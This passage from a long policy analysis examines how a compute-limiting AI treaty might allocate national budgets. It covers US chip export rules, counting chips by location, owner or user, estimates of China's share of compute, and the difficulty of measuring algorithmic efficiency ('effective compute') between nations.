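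Because the quota was in TPP, better chips used it up faster. Its 790 million TPP would cover about 14,000 B300s or 5,600 VR200s, so the rule became much stricter over time than a plain limit of 50,000 chips would have been. World supply was also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's estimated 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 20 million. An equal split among the 193 UN members would have given each about 104,000, twice the American quota.

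BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* has a dashboard for listing each country's allocation and how much of it BIS had already licensed. Only exports from 1 January 2025 counted, so countries that had bought chips earlier kept them and still received the full allocation. BIS declined to set allocations for later years, saying that security needs and the industry were changing too fast.

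The exceptions were larger than the quotas. A company could apply for one of two kinds of authorisation, and chips sent to an authorised company did not count against the host country's quota. According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), eligibility depended on where the company had its headquarters. Firms from the top group of countries could get universal status, which let them put up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-group country if they kept at least three quarters of the total in the United States and allied countries. American firms had to keep at least half at home. Firms from the middle group could get national status, which would let them buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*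 (2025).

Seven per cent of Google's computing power at the end of 2025 would have been about 350,000 H100-equivalents, or seven times a national quota. A country that attracted Google could therefore have hosted eight times as much computing power as a neighbour with the same quota that did not. The equal quotas mattered most to countries that no large cloud company wanted to build in, or that preferred to own their chips.

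BIS never applied the rule. Companies would have had to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. So there is no evidence of how companies or governments would have behaved under the quotas, and the rule is useful mainly as a detailed example of how to design them. As a supplier rationing its customers, the United States set the quotas, gave itself none, and asked no other country to agree.

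The replacement took eighteen months. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). BIS had said it planned to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and introduce a more streamlined way to export American AI securely. It withdrew the draft on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

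The rule issued in November 2026 formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and set no national quotas in its place. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it also abolished the country groups and the authorisations for companies. The new licence requirement depends on who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts this at about 750 H100s. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that work together as one pool, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two sites.

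Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says the new rule covers even customers from unrestricted countries if they train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one. It exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence too, because BIS thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this requirement excludes buyers whose parent company is American.

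The principle has changed more than the numbers. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new position a significant exception to that advice. The Diffusion Rule counted an ordinary chip against the quota of the country where it was located, whereas the November rule depends mainly on the customer's nationality.

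### Place, owner and user

An American cloud company might own 100,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre and rent them all to a Chinese developer. A treaty would count these chips against Malaysia's share if it assigned chips by location, against the American share if by owner, and against the Chinese share if by user.

American rules would have treated this data centre in three ways within two years. Under the Diffusion Rule, it would have been twice Malaysia's standard quota if the cloud company had no authorisation, and would not have counted against any country's quota if the company had one. Under the November rule, it needs a licence because it gives the Chinese developer about 130 times the permitted amount.

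Across the AI supply chain, as with chips, activity often takes place outside the owner's home country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divided the supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries had a position in each. Swiss companies held nine positions, but activity in Switzerland accounted for only one. Vietnamese companies held one position, while activity in Vietnam accounted for four. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's nationality nor its location is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

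Ownership is not always clear either. Epoch AI notes that developers and outside investors jointly own some AI data centres, and it assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria. BIS met the same problem in the Diffusion Rule, since one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may guard the site or use the machines. It told the owner of the chips to apply for the authorisation. A treaty could look to the headquarters of the ultimate parent company, as BIS does, but companies can move their headquarters.

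Users are harder still to identify. OpenAI rents almost all the hardware it uses, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its main suppliers are all American, so counting chips by user instead of owner doesn't change the national total, but it would if OpenAI rented from a French company. When a hospital in Kenya uses an American model that runs in Ireland, the user could be the hospital or the model's developer. Counting customers like the hospital would mean tracing billions of requests, so a treaty would probably treat the company that rents the chips as the user.

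### Why China's share is 5%, 10% or 15%

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ by a factor of three. Much of the difference comes from what each one counts.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by number, by destination, 2022 to June 2026 | not given | 18% |
| Rated computing power, by destination, 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | just under 10% |
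| Rated computing power, by owner, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% |
| Rated computing power that Chinese users can reach, including smuggled and rented chips | not given | about 14% |

The figures by destination come from Epoch AI's analysis of customs records and domestic production, summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*, and include the chips that China makes itself. The American figure by owner is a minimum, because it covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which Epoch AI estimates held 71% between them. Other American companies, such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, also own large numbers of chips. The last figure divides ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents by a world total of about 20 million.

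The figure of just over 5% leaves out two large groups of chips, one of which is smuggled hardware. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). It estimates that the median would make up about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. That is 10% of 20 million, close to the share by destination. The agreement is partly luck, since the two estimates cover different periods and customs records may miss some of the smuggled chips.

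The other group is American chips that Chinese companies legally rent in foreign data centres. Neither the figures by owner nor Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling include them. According to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), IFP estimated in October 2026 that remote access would provide about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027, with three quarters of this remote compute now in Southeast Asia. If 2 million H100-equivalents make up the other 76%, the total is about 2.6 million, or 13% of the world's compute, which is near ChinaTalk's figure.

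ChinaTalk reached 2.8 million in two separate ways, by adding up the supply of chips and by working out how much compute Chinese models need. It is confident in the number only to within a factor of ten, which it attributes to the secrecy of smugglers and of companies that rent out chips.

The older estimate of about 15% comes from data Epoch AI collected in 2025 on known AI supercomputers, sorted by the country where each machine stood. Counting chips by location rather than owner explains little of the gap with 5%, because Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China. The incomplete sample is a better explanation. It covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI computing power, so it could easily miss much of Google's fleet, and every missing American machine makes China's share look larger. The Chinese data also had gaps, and a Federal Reserve (2026) analysis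 that used Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025 treats the Chinese amounts as lower bounds.

Banyan Hill reports that the United States received 60% to 63% of new AI computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share by ownership has fallen over time. For a treaty signed today, the better figures are just over 5% for what Chinese companies legally own, about 10% for what is located in China, and something like 13% or 14% for what those companies can use. The 15% figure should not serve as a baseline for any of these.

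### Who gains from each way of counting

Whether a treaty counts chips by who owns them or by who can use them matters a great deal to China. Suppose China's share were 3 million H100-equivalents. If the treaty counted chips by legal owner, China would have used a little over 1 million of its share at the end of 2025 and could almost triple its stock. If the treaty counted all the chips that Chinese companies can use, China would already have been at about 2.8 million, with almost no room to grow.

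Counting chips by the country they are in favours developers who rent, because a developer whose own country has reached its limit can rent chips in one that has not. If every nation had an equal share, many would be below their limit, since few can afford 100,000 H100s. China would gain most at present, because US export controls have already pushed its companies into renting abroad. But American cloud companies could do the same, and they have more money and already run data centres in dozens of countries.

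A country with an unused share would then have something to sell. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) argues that a poor country with cheap electricity has little to offer today. In its trade model of 85 countries, the cost of producing compute varies by only 12% to 20% between them, because everyone pays about the same for hardware, so small differences in regulation, financing or trust can cancel the benefit of cheap power. A binding cap would change this, since a share of the cap might be worth more than the electricity. A small state could charge foreign companies to use its share without training any models itself, much as some states earn money by registering foreign ships.

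Counting chips by their owner's country favours countries that host data centres. Malaysia could accept any number of American data centres and keep its whole share for Malaysian companies. It would gain construction work, taxes and some practical power over the machines, since its police, unlike American officials, could reach them. But cloud companies would build where they trust the government, and Lokshin finds that a lack of credible institutions limits most developing countries more than the price of electricity does. The hosts that gained would therefore mostly be those that already attract data centres.

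The United States would gain least from counting chips by owner, because American companies would have to fit their worldwide fleets into one national share, including chips used by foreign customers. If the treaty counted by user instead, chips that an American cloud company rented to a Brazilian bank would count against Brazil's share, and those rented to Chinese customers would count against China's. Washington has already moved its export controls in this direction, so it would probably find counting by user the easiest to accept.

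Counting by user is hard to enforce. IFP observes that cloud providers rarely disclose who their customers are or how much each one uses. The November rule tries to force them to find out by requiring suppliers to presume that something is wrong if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers. That works when one country makes the chips everybody wants and can refuse to sell them, but a treaty organisation would have no such power of its own.

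A census of buildings is easier, and some governments are starting to collect the information it needs. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose the GPUs they import and the power they use. But a count by place could still miss many chips. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

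Smuggled chips would be a problem for any treaty, because a country that declares them admits how it got them. If China left 660,000 H100-equivalents out of its first declaration, its hidden reserve would be thirteen times the size of a Diffusion Rule quota. An amnesty for chips declared at the start might be the only way to get an accurate baseline, though it would reward the country that had smuggled the most.

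A country's share of the chip budget is also only a limit, and somebody still has to supply the chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one. An equal share in TPP would therefore be of little use to China unless the treaty also obliged the United States to sell it chips. Most other countries have no chip industry and would depend on the same few suppliers to fill their shares.

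Negotiators could combine two methods. The host country could count and inspect the chips on its territory, since only it can enter the buildings, and the treaty could then count those chips against the budget of the renter's country. Chips without a declared tenant could count against the host's budget, which would give the host a reason to find out who rents them. This would keep foreign companies from using up the host's budget and stop tenants from using any part of it that was left over, but a government that wanted to help a tenant hide could still report the chips as its own.

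## What is effective compute, and can it be measured well enough to allocate?

A budget in FLOP gives the same allowance to two nations even if one of them needs half as many operations to train an equally good model. Effective compute corrects for this difference:

Effective compute = C × A(t)

C is the number of operations in FLOP. A(t) is algorithmic efficiency at time t, relative to a reference date on which A equals 1.

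Suppose a treaty takes January 2027 as its reference date. Some years later, a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, using methods four times as efficient as those of January 2027. The run counts as 4 × 10^26 reference FLOP, because a developer using the old methods would have needed that many operations to train an equally good model. A nation with an annual share of 10^27 reference FLOP would have enough for two and a half such runs a year.

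Negotiators would care more about the formula rearranged to show how much compute a nation may use. A share of E reference FLOP allows E ÷ A actual operations. A share of 10^27 allows 10^27 operations at A = 1 but only 2.5 × 10^26 at A = 4, so an error in A directly changes the allowance.

Effective compute is attractive as a unit because a cap in plain FLOP gets looser as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A cap in effective compute would stay equally tight if someone could measure A.

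Many published growth rates for effective compute include growth in C, so they are easy to misread as growth in A. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates about tenfold growth a year by multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for greater spending and 3 for better algorithms. Only the factor of 3 is growth in A. The rates below are for A alone.

### From AlexNet to language models

The measure goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI paper that counted the operations needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown retrained newer models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, until each one reached AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through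 the photographs and each pass took half as many operations. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year.

They also defined effective compute as the number of operations that the methods of 2012 would have needed to match a model from 2018. Between 2012 and 2018, the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency improved 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They rightly called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, because their experiment measured how few operations newer methods needed to match a model from 2012, which is much easier to find out.

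The result also depended on small decisions. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes instead of 90, when the model was almost as accurate, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Machine translation improved much faster than image recognition, improving 61-fold in three years.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used statistics instead of retraining classifiers. It took published results for more than a hundred image classifiers and fitted a statistical model in which accuracy depends on compute, the amount of data and the year. The effect of the year captures what compute and data don't explain. The paper found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months), which is a 2.5-fold reduction per year.

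Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did the same kind of work for language models in 2024. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (interval 4.5 to 14.3 months) across 231 models from 2012 to 2023. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, which later writers usually round to three. It became the standard figure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its range of roughly two to six times a year.

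### The estimates since late 2025

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around a practical obstacle. A benchmark, a standard test for AI models, is usually too easy within a year or two, so researchers can't use it to compare models over a long period. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, much as an examiner might compare pupils who sat different but overlapping papers. They then related capability to training compute:

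Capability = k × log(FLOP) + b

The slope k is the gain from training with more compute using the same methods, and the constant b is the quality of those methods. The estimate of k uses three families of Meta's open Llama models, because Meta trained each family with one recipe at several sizes. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

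The estimate ranges from 1 to 50 times a year. Much of that range comes from k, which is estimated from twelve models. Using the slope of the Llama 2 family alone gives 4 times a year, and using that of Llama 3.1 gives 20. Other methods in the same paper gave 2.7 (from a slope fitted to every model with a compute estimate), 20 (from a simple regression) and about 10 (from looking directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute).

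Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, trusted the direct method more. Scher belongs to MIRI's Technical Governance Team and was also the first author of the draft treaty. For each of several levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he measured how fast the lowest compute used to reach that level fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward levels with better data was about 60-fold. One level gave 2-fold and another gave 30,000-fold. After considering the other literature, Scher estimated 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

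Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two models trained with a lot of compute and poor methods, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Scher left them out and got 16 and 44. Shah accepted that his objection was wrong, but still thought such widely scattered results were a sign of an unreliable method. Despite this disagreement, their forecasts were fairly similar. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher expected somebody to match it a year later with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah expected 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction, though Shah thought benchmark scores exaggerate the real improvement.

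In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who was lead author on the 2024 and 2025 studies, revised the figure upwards. His guess was about 10 times a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he added that the number might change from one day to the next. Other estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a calculation based on the falling price of using open models, which gives 3.2 times a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Amodei, who can see Anthropic's private data, made a guess in 2025 of about 4 times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

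| Source | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, statistical model | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Language models, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | The most capable language models | 6× | 1–50× |
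| Scher | Language models catching up with earlier ones | 16× or 60× | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training, informal judgement | 10× | 2–50× |

The yearly rates in the first three rows are converted from halving or doubling times. Epoch AI has since recalculated the 2024 study's interval with newer data and now reports a much wider one, 1.5 to 64. Over six years of research, the estimates have risen and their ranges have widened.

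### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of effective compute depend heavily on which test the researcher chooses and which score counts as a pass. Erdil and Besiroglu showed this by using their model to estimate how fast compute requirements fell for different levels of accuracy on ImageNet.

| Accuracy to reach | Halving time | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
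| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.7 months | about 250,000× |

The 250,000-fold yearly improvement in the last row overstates real algorithmic progress. The older methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute, so the newer ones appear to save an enormous amount. A treaty that tested for the very best performance would have the same problem, and one that tested for an easily reached level would understate the leaders' advantage.

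The subject of the test also matters. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best scores that developers reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, using six benchmarks and about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. On four of the benchmarks, a curve fitted to earlier models also described later ones well. In mathematical reasoning, the attainable score kept rising. If a treaty had used one of the four stable benchmarks, measured A might have barely changed, while a mathematics benchmark would have shown steady gains. A nation whose companies specialise in mathematics would therefore prefer one of the stable benchmarks, which would not count those gains.

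Matching an old capability, which is what Scher measured, is also a different task from reaching a new one. A developer that is catching up knows that the goal is possible, and can train on the output of the model that got there first. Such training, called distillation, takes very little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because the small model's FLOP omits the compute that trained the large one. They acknowledge that they may have missed some, since companies often don't disclose distillation. Scher included distilled models, arguing that developers will always use existing models to build new ones.

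This choice determines which country a treaty holds responsible for efficiency gains. If Sudria distils a model from Norland, its measured A goes up and its allowance goes down, even though it only copied. If the treaty ignored distillation, Sudria could copy freely.

Another difficulty is that A may not be a single number at any given time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers infer A as a residual, the part of the improvement that compute doesn't explain, just as economists infer productivity from growth that labour and capital don't explain. That only works if a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally, and the paper argues that recent progress has mostly helped large ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design language model developers use today, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times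 as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The experiment used runs of at most 10^18 FLOP, so applying its results to modern runs of 10^25 or more means extrapolating to runs at least ten million times larger.

If that pattern holds at modern sizes, two nations with the same knowledge but different budgets would have different values of A. Negotiators would need A to set each nation's budget, but A would itself depend on that budget. They could avoid this by measuring every nation at one agreed run size, but the result would be wrong for anyone who trained at another size.

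Better data is also part of what the studies call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI thinks improvements in data may account for most of the gain, as companies have moved from raw web pages to filtered, synthetic and purpose-made examples. Companies spend billions of dollars on this data. A rich country that bought better data would therefore appear to have better algorithms.

The estimates are weakest for post-training, where AI has changed most. Companies publish little about how much compute they use at this stage, so most studies leave out much of what it contributes. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on difficult science and mathematics tests. Part of such a gain comes from the extra computation a model uses each time it answers. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort without counting that computation, which makes them look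 more efficient to train than they otherwise would.

Missing data can produce absurd estimates of efficiency gains. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues note that a careless analyst could read this as a fivefold gain in one month, which is 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. The gap is a difference between two companies, and neither one's efficiency changed that much in a month.

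### What a treaty would have to measure

Almost all of this research concerns how fast A grows, but dividing a budget requires the ratio of A between nations at one moment. If every nation's methods improve threefold, each nation's allowance falls to a third and their shares stay the same, but if Norland's methods improve and Sudria's don't, the shares change.

An error in that ratio changes each country's share. Norland's algorithms are twice as good as Sudria's, so an equal division of effective compute gave it 3.3 × 10^26 operations. If the experts could only say that the ratio was between 1 and 4, Norland's allowance could be anywhere from 5 × 10^26 down to 2 × 10^26, and its delegation would have good reason to insist on the higher figure. A range of 1 to 4 is optimistic by the literature's standards. Even the 2024 study, with 231 models, had an interval of 1.8 to 6.3 for a single year's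 progress.

The best evidence on how much compute efficiency varies at a given time comes from companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute developers need for the same capability differed by a factor of up to 61. It also varied widely between models from the same developer, partly because training is unpredictable. A national value for A would have to average over all of a country's developers and models, and the country could raise or lower that average by choosing which models to submit.

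One way to measure A would be to rate each nation every year or two, using a sample of its models, and divide its share by the rating. Inspectors would then need an honest figure for the operations behind each sampled model, and the rating would go out of date between reviews. If A grew tenfold a year, a two-year-old rating could be wrong by a factor of a hundred for a nation that had kept improving while the others stood still.

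Another option is to **score each model**. The treaty organisation would test a finished model, work out how many operations the methods of the reference date would have needed for the same score, and deduct that number from the nation's share. The calculation would not use the declared FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP at A = 4 and a run of 2 × 10^26 at A = 2 would each use 4 × 10^26 operations of the share, because they produced equally good models. This would also close the distillation gap left by a budget in plain FLOP, since a distilled model would use as much of the share as any other model of the same quality.

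Scoring models has two large drawbacks. Governments could not plan, because nobody knows a model's score until training ends. A company whose training run went better than expected could also put its country over the limit without using more operations than it had intended.

The treaty organisation would also need a reference curve showing what score the methods of January 2027 reach at each amount of compute. It could draw the curve by training a family of models at several sizes, but the newest models would soon be better than any of them. To find how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a model from 2030, it would have to extrapolate or run those methods at a scale that may be far beyond any existing cluster. Hernandez and Brown's 2020 definition has the same problem. Scher chose to measure catch-up instead, partly because that doesn't require estimating what old methods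 would have needed.

Most of a nation's computing would not fit either method, because experiments have no score to convert and inference has its own kind of efficiency. Developers can improve that efficiency without changing how they train models, so a budget covering all AI chips would need a second A for inference and someone to decide how to combine the two.

None of this is visible in the hardware. A chip looks much the same and draws about as much power whether it runs an efficient algorithm or a wasteful one. An inspector with full access to a data centre could count its chips and estimate its operations to within a factor of two, and still know nothing about A. Checking A would require the training records, a description of the data and access to the model, which companies guard more closely than the size of their clusters.

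### Why a nation would hide its progress

No treaty has used this unit, so there is no record of how governments would respond to it. But the formula gives them a clear reason to conceal what they know, and the gain from doing so is easy to calculate.

Norland and Sudria each have a budget of 6.7 × 10^26 reference FLOP, defined by Sudria's methods. Norland's methods are twice as efficient (A = 2), so it may run 3.3 × 10^26 operations. Its researchers then double its efficiency again.

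| What Norland does | Operations it may run | What they are worth in reference FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the improvement (A = 4) | 1.7 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^26 |
| Hides the improvement (rating stays at A = 2) | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

If Norland reports the improvement, it saves some electricity and chip time but can't train anything better than before. If it hides the improvement, it gets twice as much effective compute as Sudria. The reward for hiding a gain is as large as the gain, so countries would be most tempted to hide the most important discoveries. Under a plain FLOP budget, Norland's allowance would be the same either way. Its companies might still keep the method from competitors, but the treaty would give its government no reason to help them.

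Sudria would have a similar motive. If Norland published its methods and Sudria adopted them, Sudria's A would rise from 1 to 2 and its allowance would fall by half. It would do better to use the methods quietly and submit older models for rating.

A company could easily hide how capable its models are by keeping the strongest for internal use and releasing a weaker one, or by training the released model to do badly on the questions in the treaty's test. The current worry about benchmarks is the opposite, that companies may prepare their models for well-known tests and score too high. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results companies had advertised with ones they had not. Scores were better on the advertised benchmarks by about a sixth of a year's progress, a difference small enough to be chance. That is reassuring about inflated scores, but it is little evidence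 about whether companies would lower their scores if their government wanted them to.

Public sales limit the deception somewhat, because companies need to sell strong models and anybody can test a model that is on sale. Treaty tests run after release could therefore catch a company that had underperformed on purpose, as long as the company wanted customers to have the full version. These tests would miss the most worrying models, such as those a military keeps for itself, because they would never be on sale.

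Under stricter inspection, inspectors from other countries would have to read the methods behind a rating to verify it. This would give away more than a chip count does, because an inspector who learned how to train a model with half the operations could take that method home. Companies would resist this access, and their governments would probably support them.

Some advocates of a slowdown might welcome the loss of incentive. Researchers have less reason to look for improvements if declaring them earns their nation no extra capability, and the MIRI draft would ban much of that research anyway. But the unit discourages only the improvements that somebody reports. Nations would lose compute by publishing their methods, so they would have a reason to stop, and everybody would then know less about how fast AI was advancing.

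### Who would gain if it worked

If A were easy to measure, nations with less efficient algorithms would receive more physical compute. If two nations had equal shares of effective compute, each one's fraction of the total operations would be the other's A divided by the sum of both. The less efficient nation would get two thirds of the operations at a ratio of 2, and ten elevenths at a ratio of 10. At 61, the largest gap between developers in the *Secret Sauce* study, the more efficient nation would get 1.6%. Two countries are unlikely to differ as much as the best and worst developers do, but even a ratio of 3 would leave the more efficient nation with a quarter.

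As with a FLOP budget, the weaker nation would need enough chips to use its allowance, so the main beneficiaries would be countries that have plenty of chips but are behind in methods.

The public evidence doesn't make clear whether China or the United States would lose operations. Shah's forecast assumed that DeepSeek's models would be more compute-efficient than most, and he described Grok 3, an American model, as one whose developer was widely believed to have made up for poor efficiency with a great deal of compute. A company that can buy as many chips as it likes has less reason to economise on operations than one under export controls. If the raters went by models such as these, China might have the higher A and lose operations to the United States.

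Raters would also know more about some countries than others. Chinese companies have published the weights and often the training details of many of their best models, while the leading American companies disclose little about theirs. China's rating would therefore rest on better data, while the rating for the United States would rest on outside estimates that its government could dispute. Countries whose companies publish more would find it harder to claim that they use compute inefficiently.

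## How unequal can nations with equal shares become?

A treaty gives three invented nations, Ardia, Bresna and Corvia, 100,000 units each. Ardia has the fastest chips, each worth 2.5 H100s, and the world's most efficient training methods. Bresna makes its own chips, each worth 0.6 of an H100, and its methods are six months behind Ardia's. Corvia uses ordinary H100s, and its methods are twelve months behind. The best methods become three times as efficient every year, so Corvia needs three times as many operations as Ardia to train an equally good model, and Bresna needs about 1.7 times as many.

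The table gives the result for each unit the negotiators might choose. It expresses effective compute as the number of H100s that would do the same work with Ardia's methods.

| Unit | Compute each nation may use (thousand H100-equivalents) | Effective compute (thousand H100s with Ardia's methods) | Ardia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Ardia 250, Bresna 60, Corvia 100 | Ardia 250, Bresna 35, Corvia 33 | 7.2 times Bresna, 7.5 times Corvia |
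| H100-equivalents or FLOP | 100 each | Ardia 100, Bresna 58, Corvia 33 | 1.7 times Bresna, 3 times Corvia |
| Effective compute | Ardia 100, Bresna 173, Corvia 300 | 100 each | None |

If the treaty counts chips, Ardia leads because it has both faster chips and more efficient methods. Its chips are 2.5 times as fast as Corvia's and its methods three times as efficient, for a combined lead of 7.5 times. Compared with Bresna, its chips are 4.2 times as fast and its methods 1.7 times as efficient, for a combined lead of 7.2 times. Bresna and Corvia end up almost level because Bresna's better methods offset its slower chips.

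Counting in H100-equivalents removes the differences due to chip speed but not those due to methods. Bresna could install 167,000 of its slow chips, and its effective compute would rise by two thirds. Corvia's would stay the same because its chips are already H100s, and Ardia's would fall from 7.5 times Corvia's to 3 times.

Equal effective compute would raise the three nations' total from 300,000 H100-equivalents to 573,000. Bresna would need 173,000, or about 289,000 of its own chips, and Corvia would need 300,000. To keep the total at 300,000, the negotiators would have to cut Ardia to 52,000 and give Bresna 91,000 and Corvia 157,000. A plain chip count would allow Ardia 250,000, almost five times that 52,000.

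### The lag formula

Whether these gaps last depends on the efficiency lag, the time by which one nation's algorithmic efficiency trails the leader's. Suppose the leader's efficiency grows g-fold a year. After t months it has grown by a factor of g^(t/12). A nation that trails by L months has the efficiency that the leader had L months earlier, which is g^((t − L)/12). Dividing the leader's efficiency by the follower's gives:

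Ratio = g^(t/12) ÷ g^((t − L)/12) = g^(L/12)

The t cancels, so a constant lag gives a constant ratio. Corvia's twelve-month lag would put it behind by a factor of three in both the first and tenth years of the treaty, even though both nations' methods would have become tens of thousands of times more efficient by the tenth.

Researchers disagree about g. The table uses the older standard figure of 3, Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6, and Scher's median of 16.

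| Efficiency growth per year (g) | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 12 months | Lag of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 6 | 36 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 16 | 256 |

For a nation four months behind, the choice of g makes fairly little difference, and the leader gets between 1.4 and 2.5 times as much out of each operation. At two years, the ratio could be 9 or 256. At 256, the follower would need 25.6 million H100-equivalents to match the leader's 100,000, which is more than the world had at the end of 2025.

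The gap widens if the lag grows. If Bresna slipped from six months behind to twelve, Ardia's advantage in methods would rise from 1.7 times to 3 times. The gap also widens if two nations improve at different speeds, even if they start level. Suppose one becomes six times as efficient each year and the other three times as efficient. The faster nation is twice as efficient as the slower one after one year, four times after two and eight times after three.

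A difference in growth rates can also be expressed as a growing lag. After three years the slower nation is 27 times as efficient as it was at the start. The faster nation passed that level after about 22 months, so the slower one is 14 months behind, and it falls back by nearly five more months every year. Even if efficiency grew fourfold a year in one nation and threefold in the other, the faster nation would be 2.4 times as efficient as the slower one after three years.

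The ratio can also shrink, because it equals the leader's improvement over the last L months. If Ardia's researchers stopped finding improvements, Corvia would catch up within a year by continuing as before.

### Access and performance

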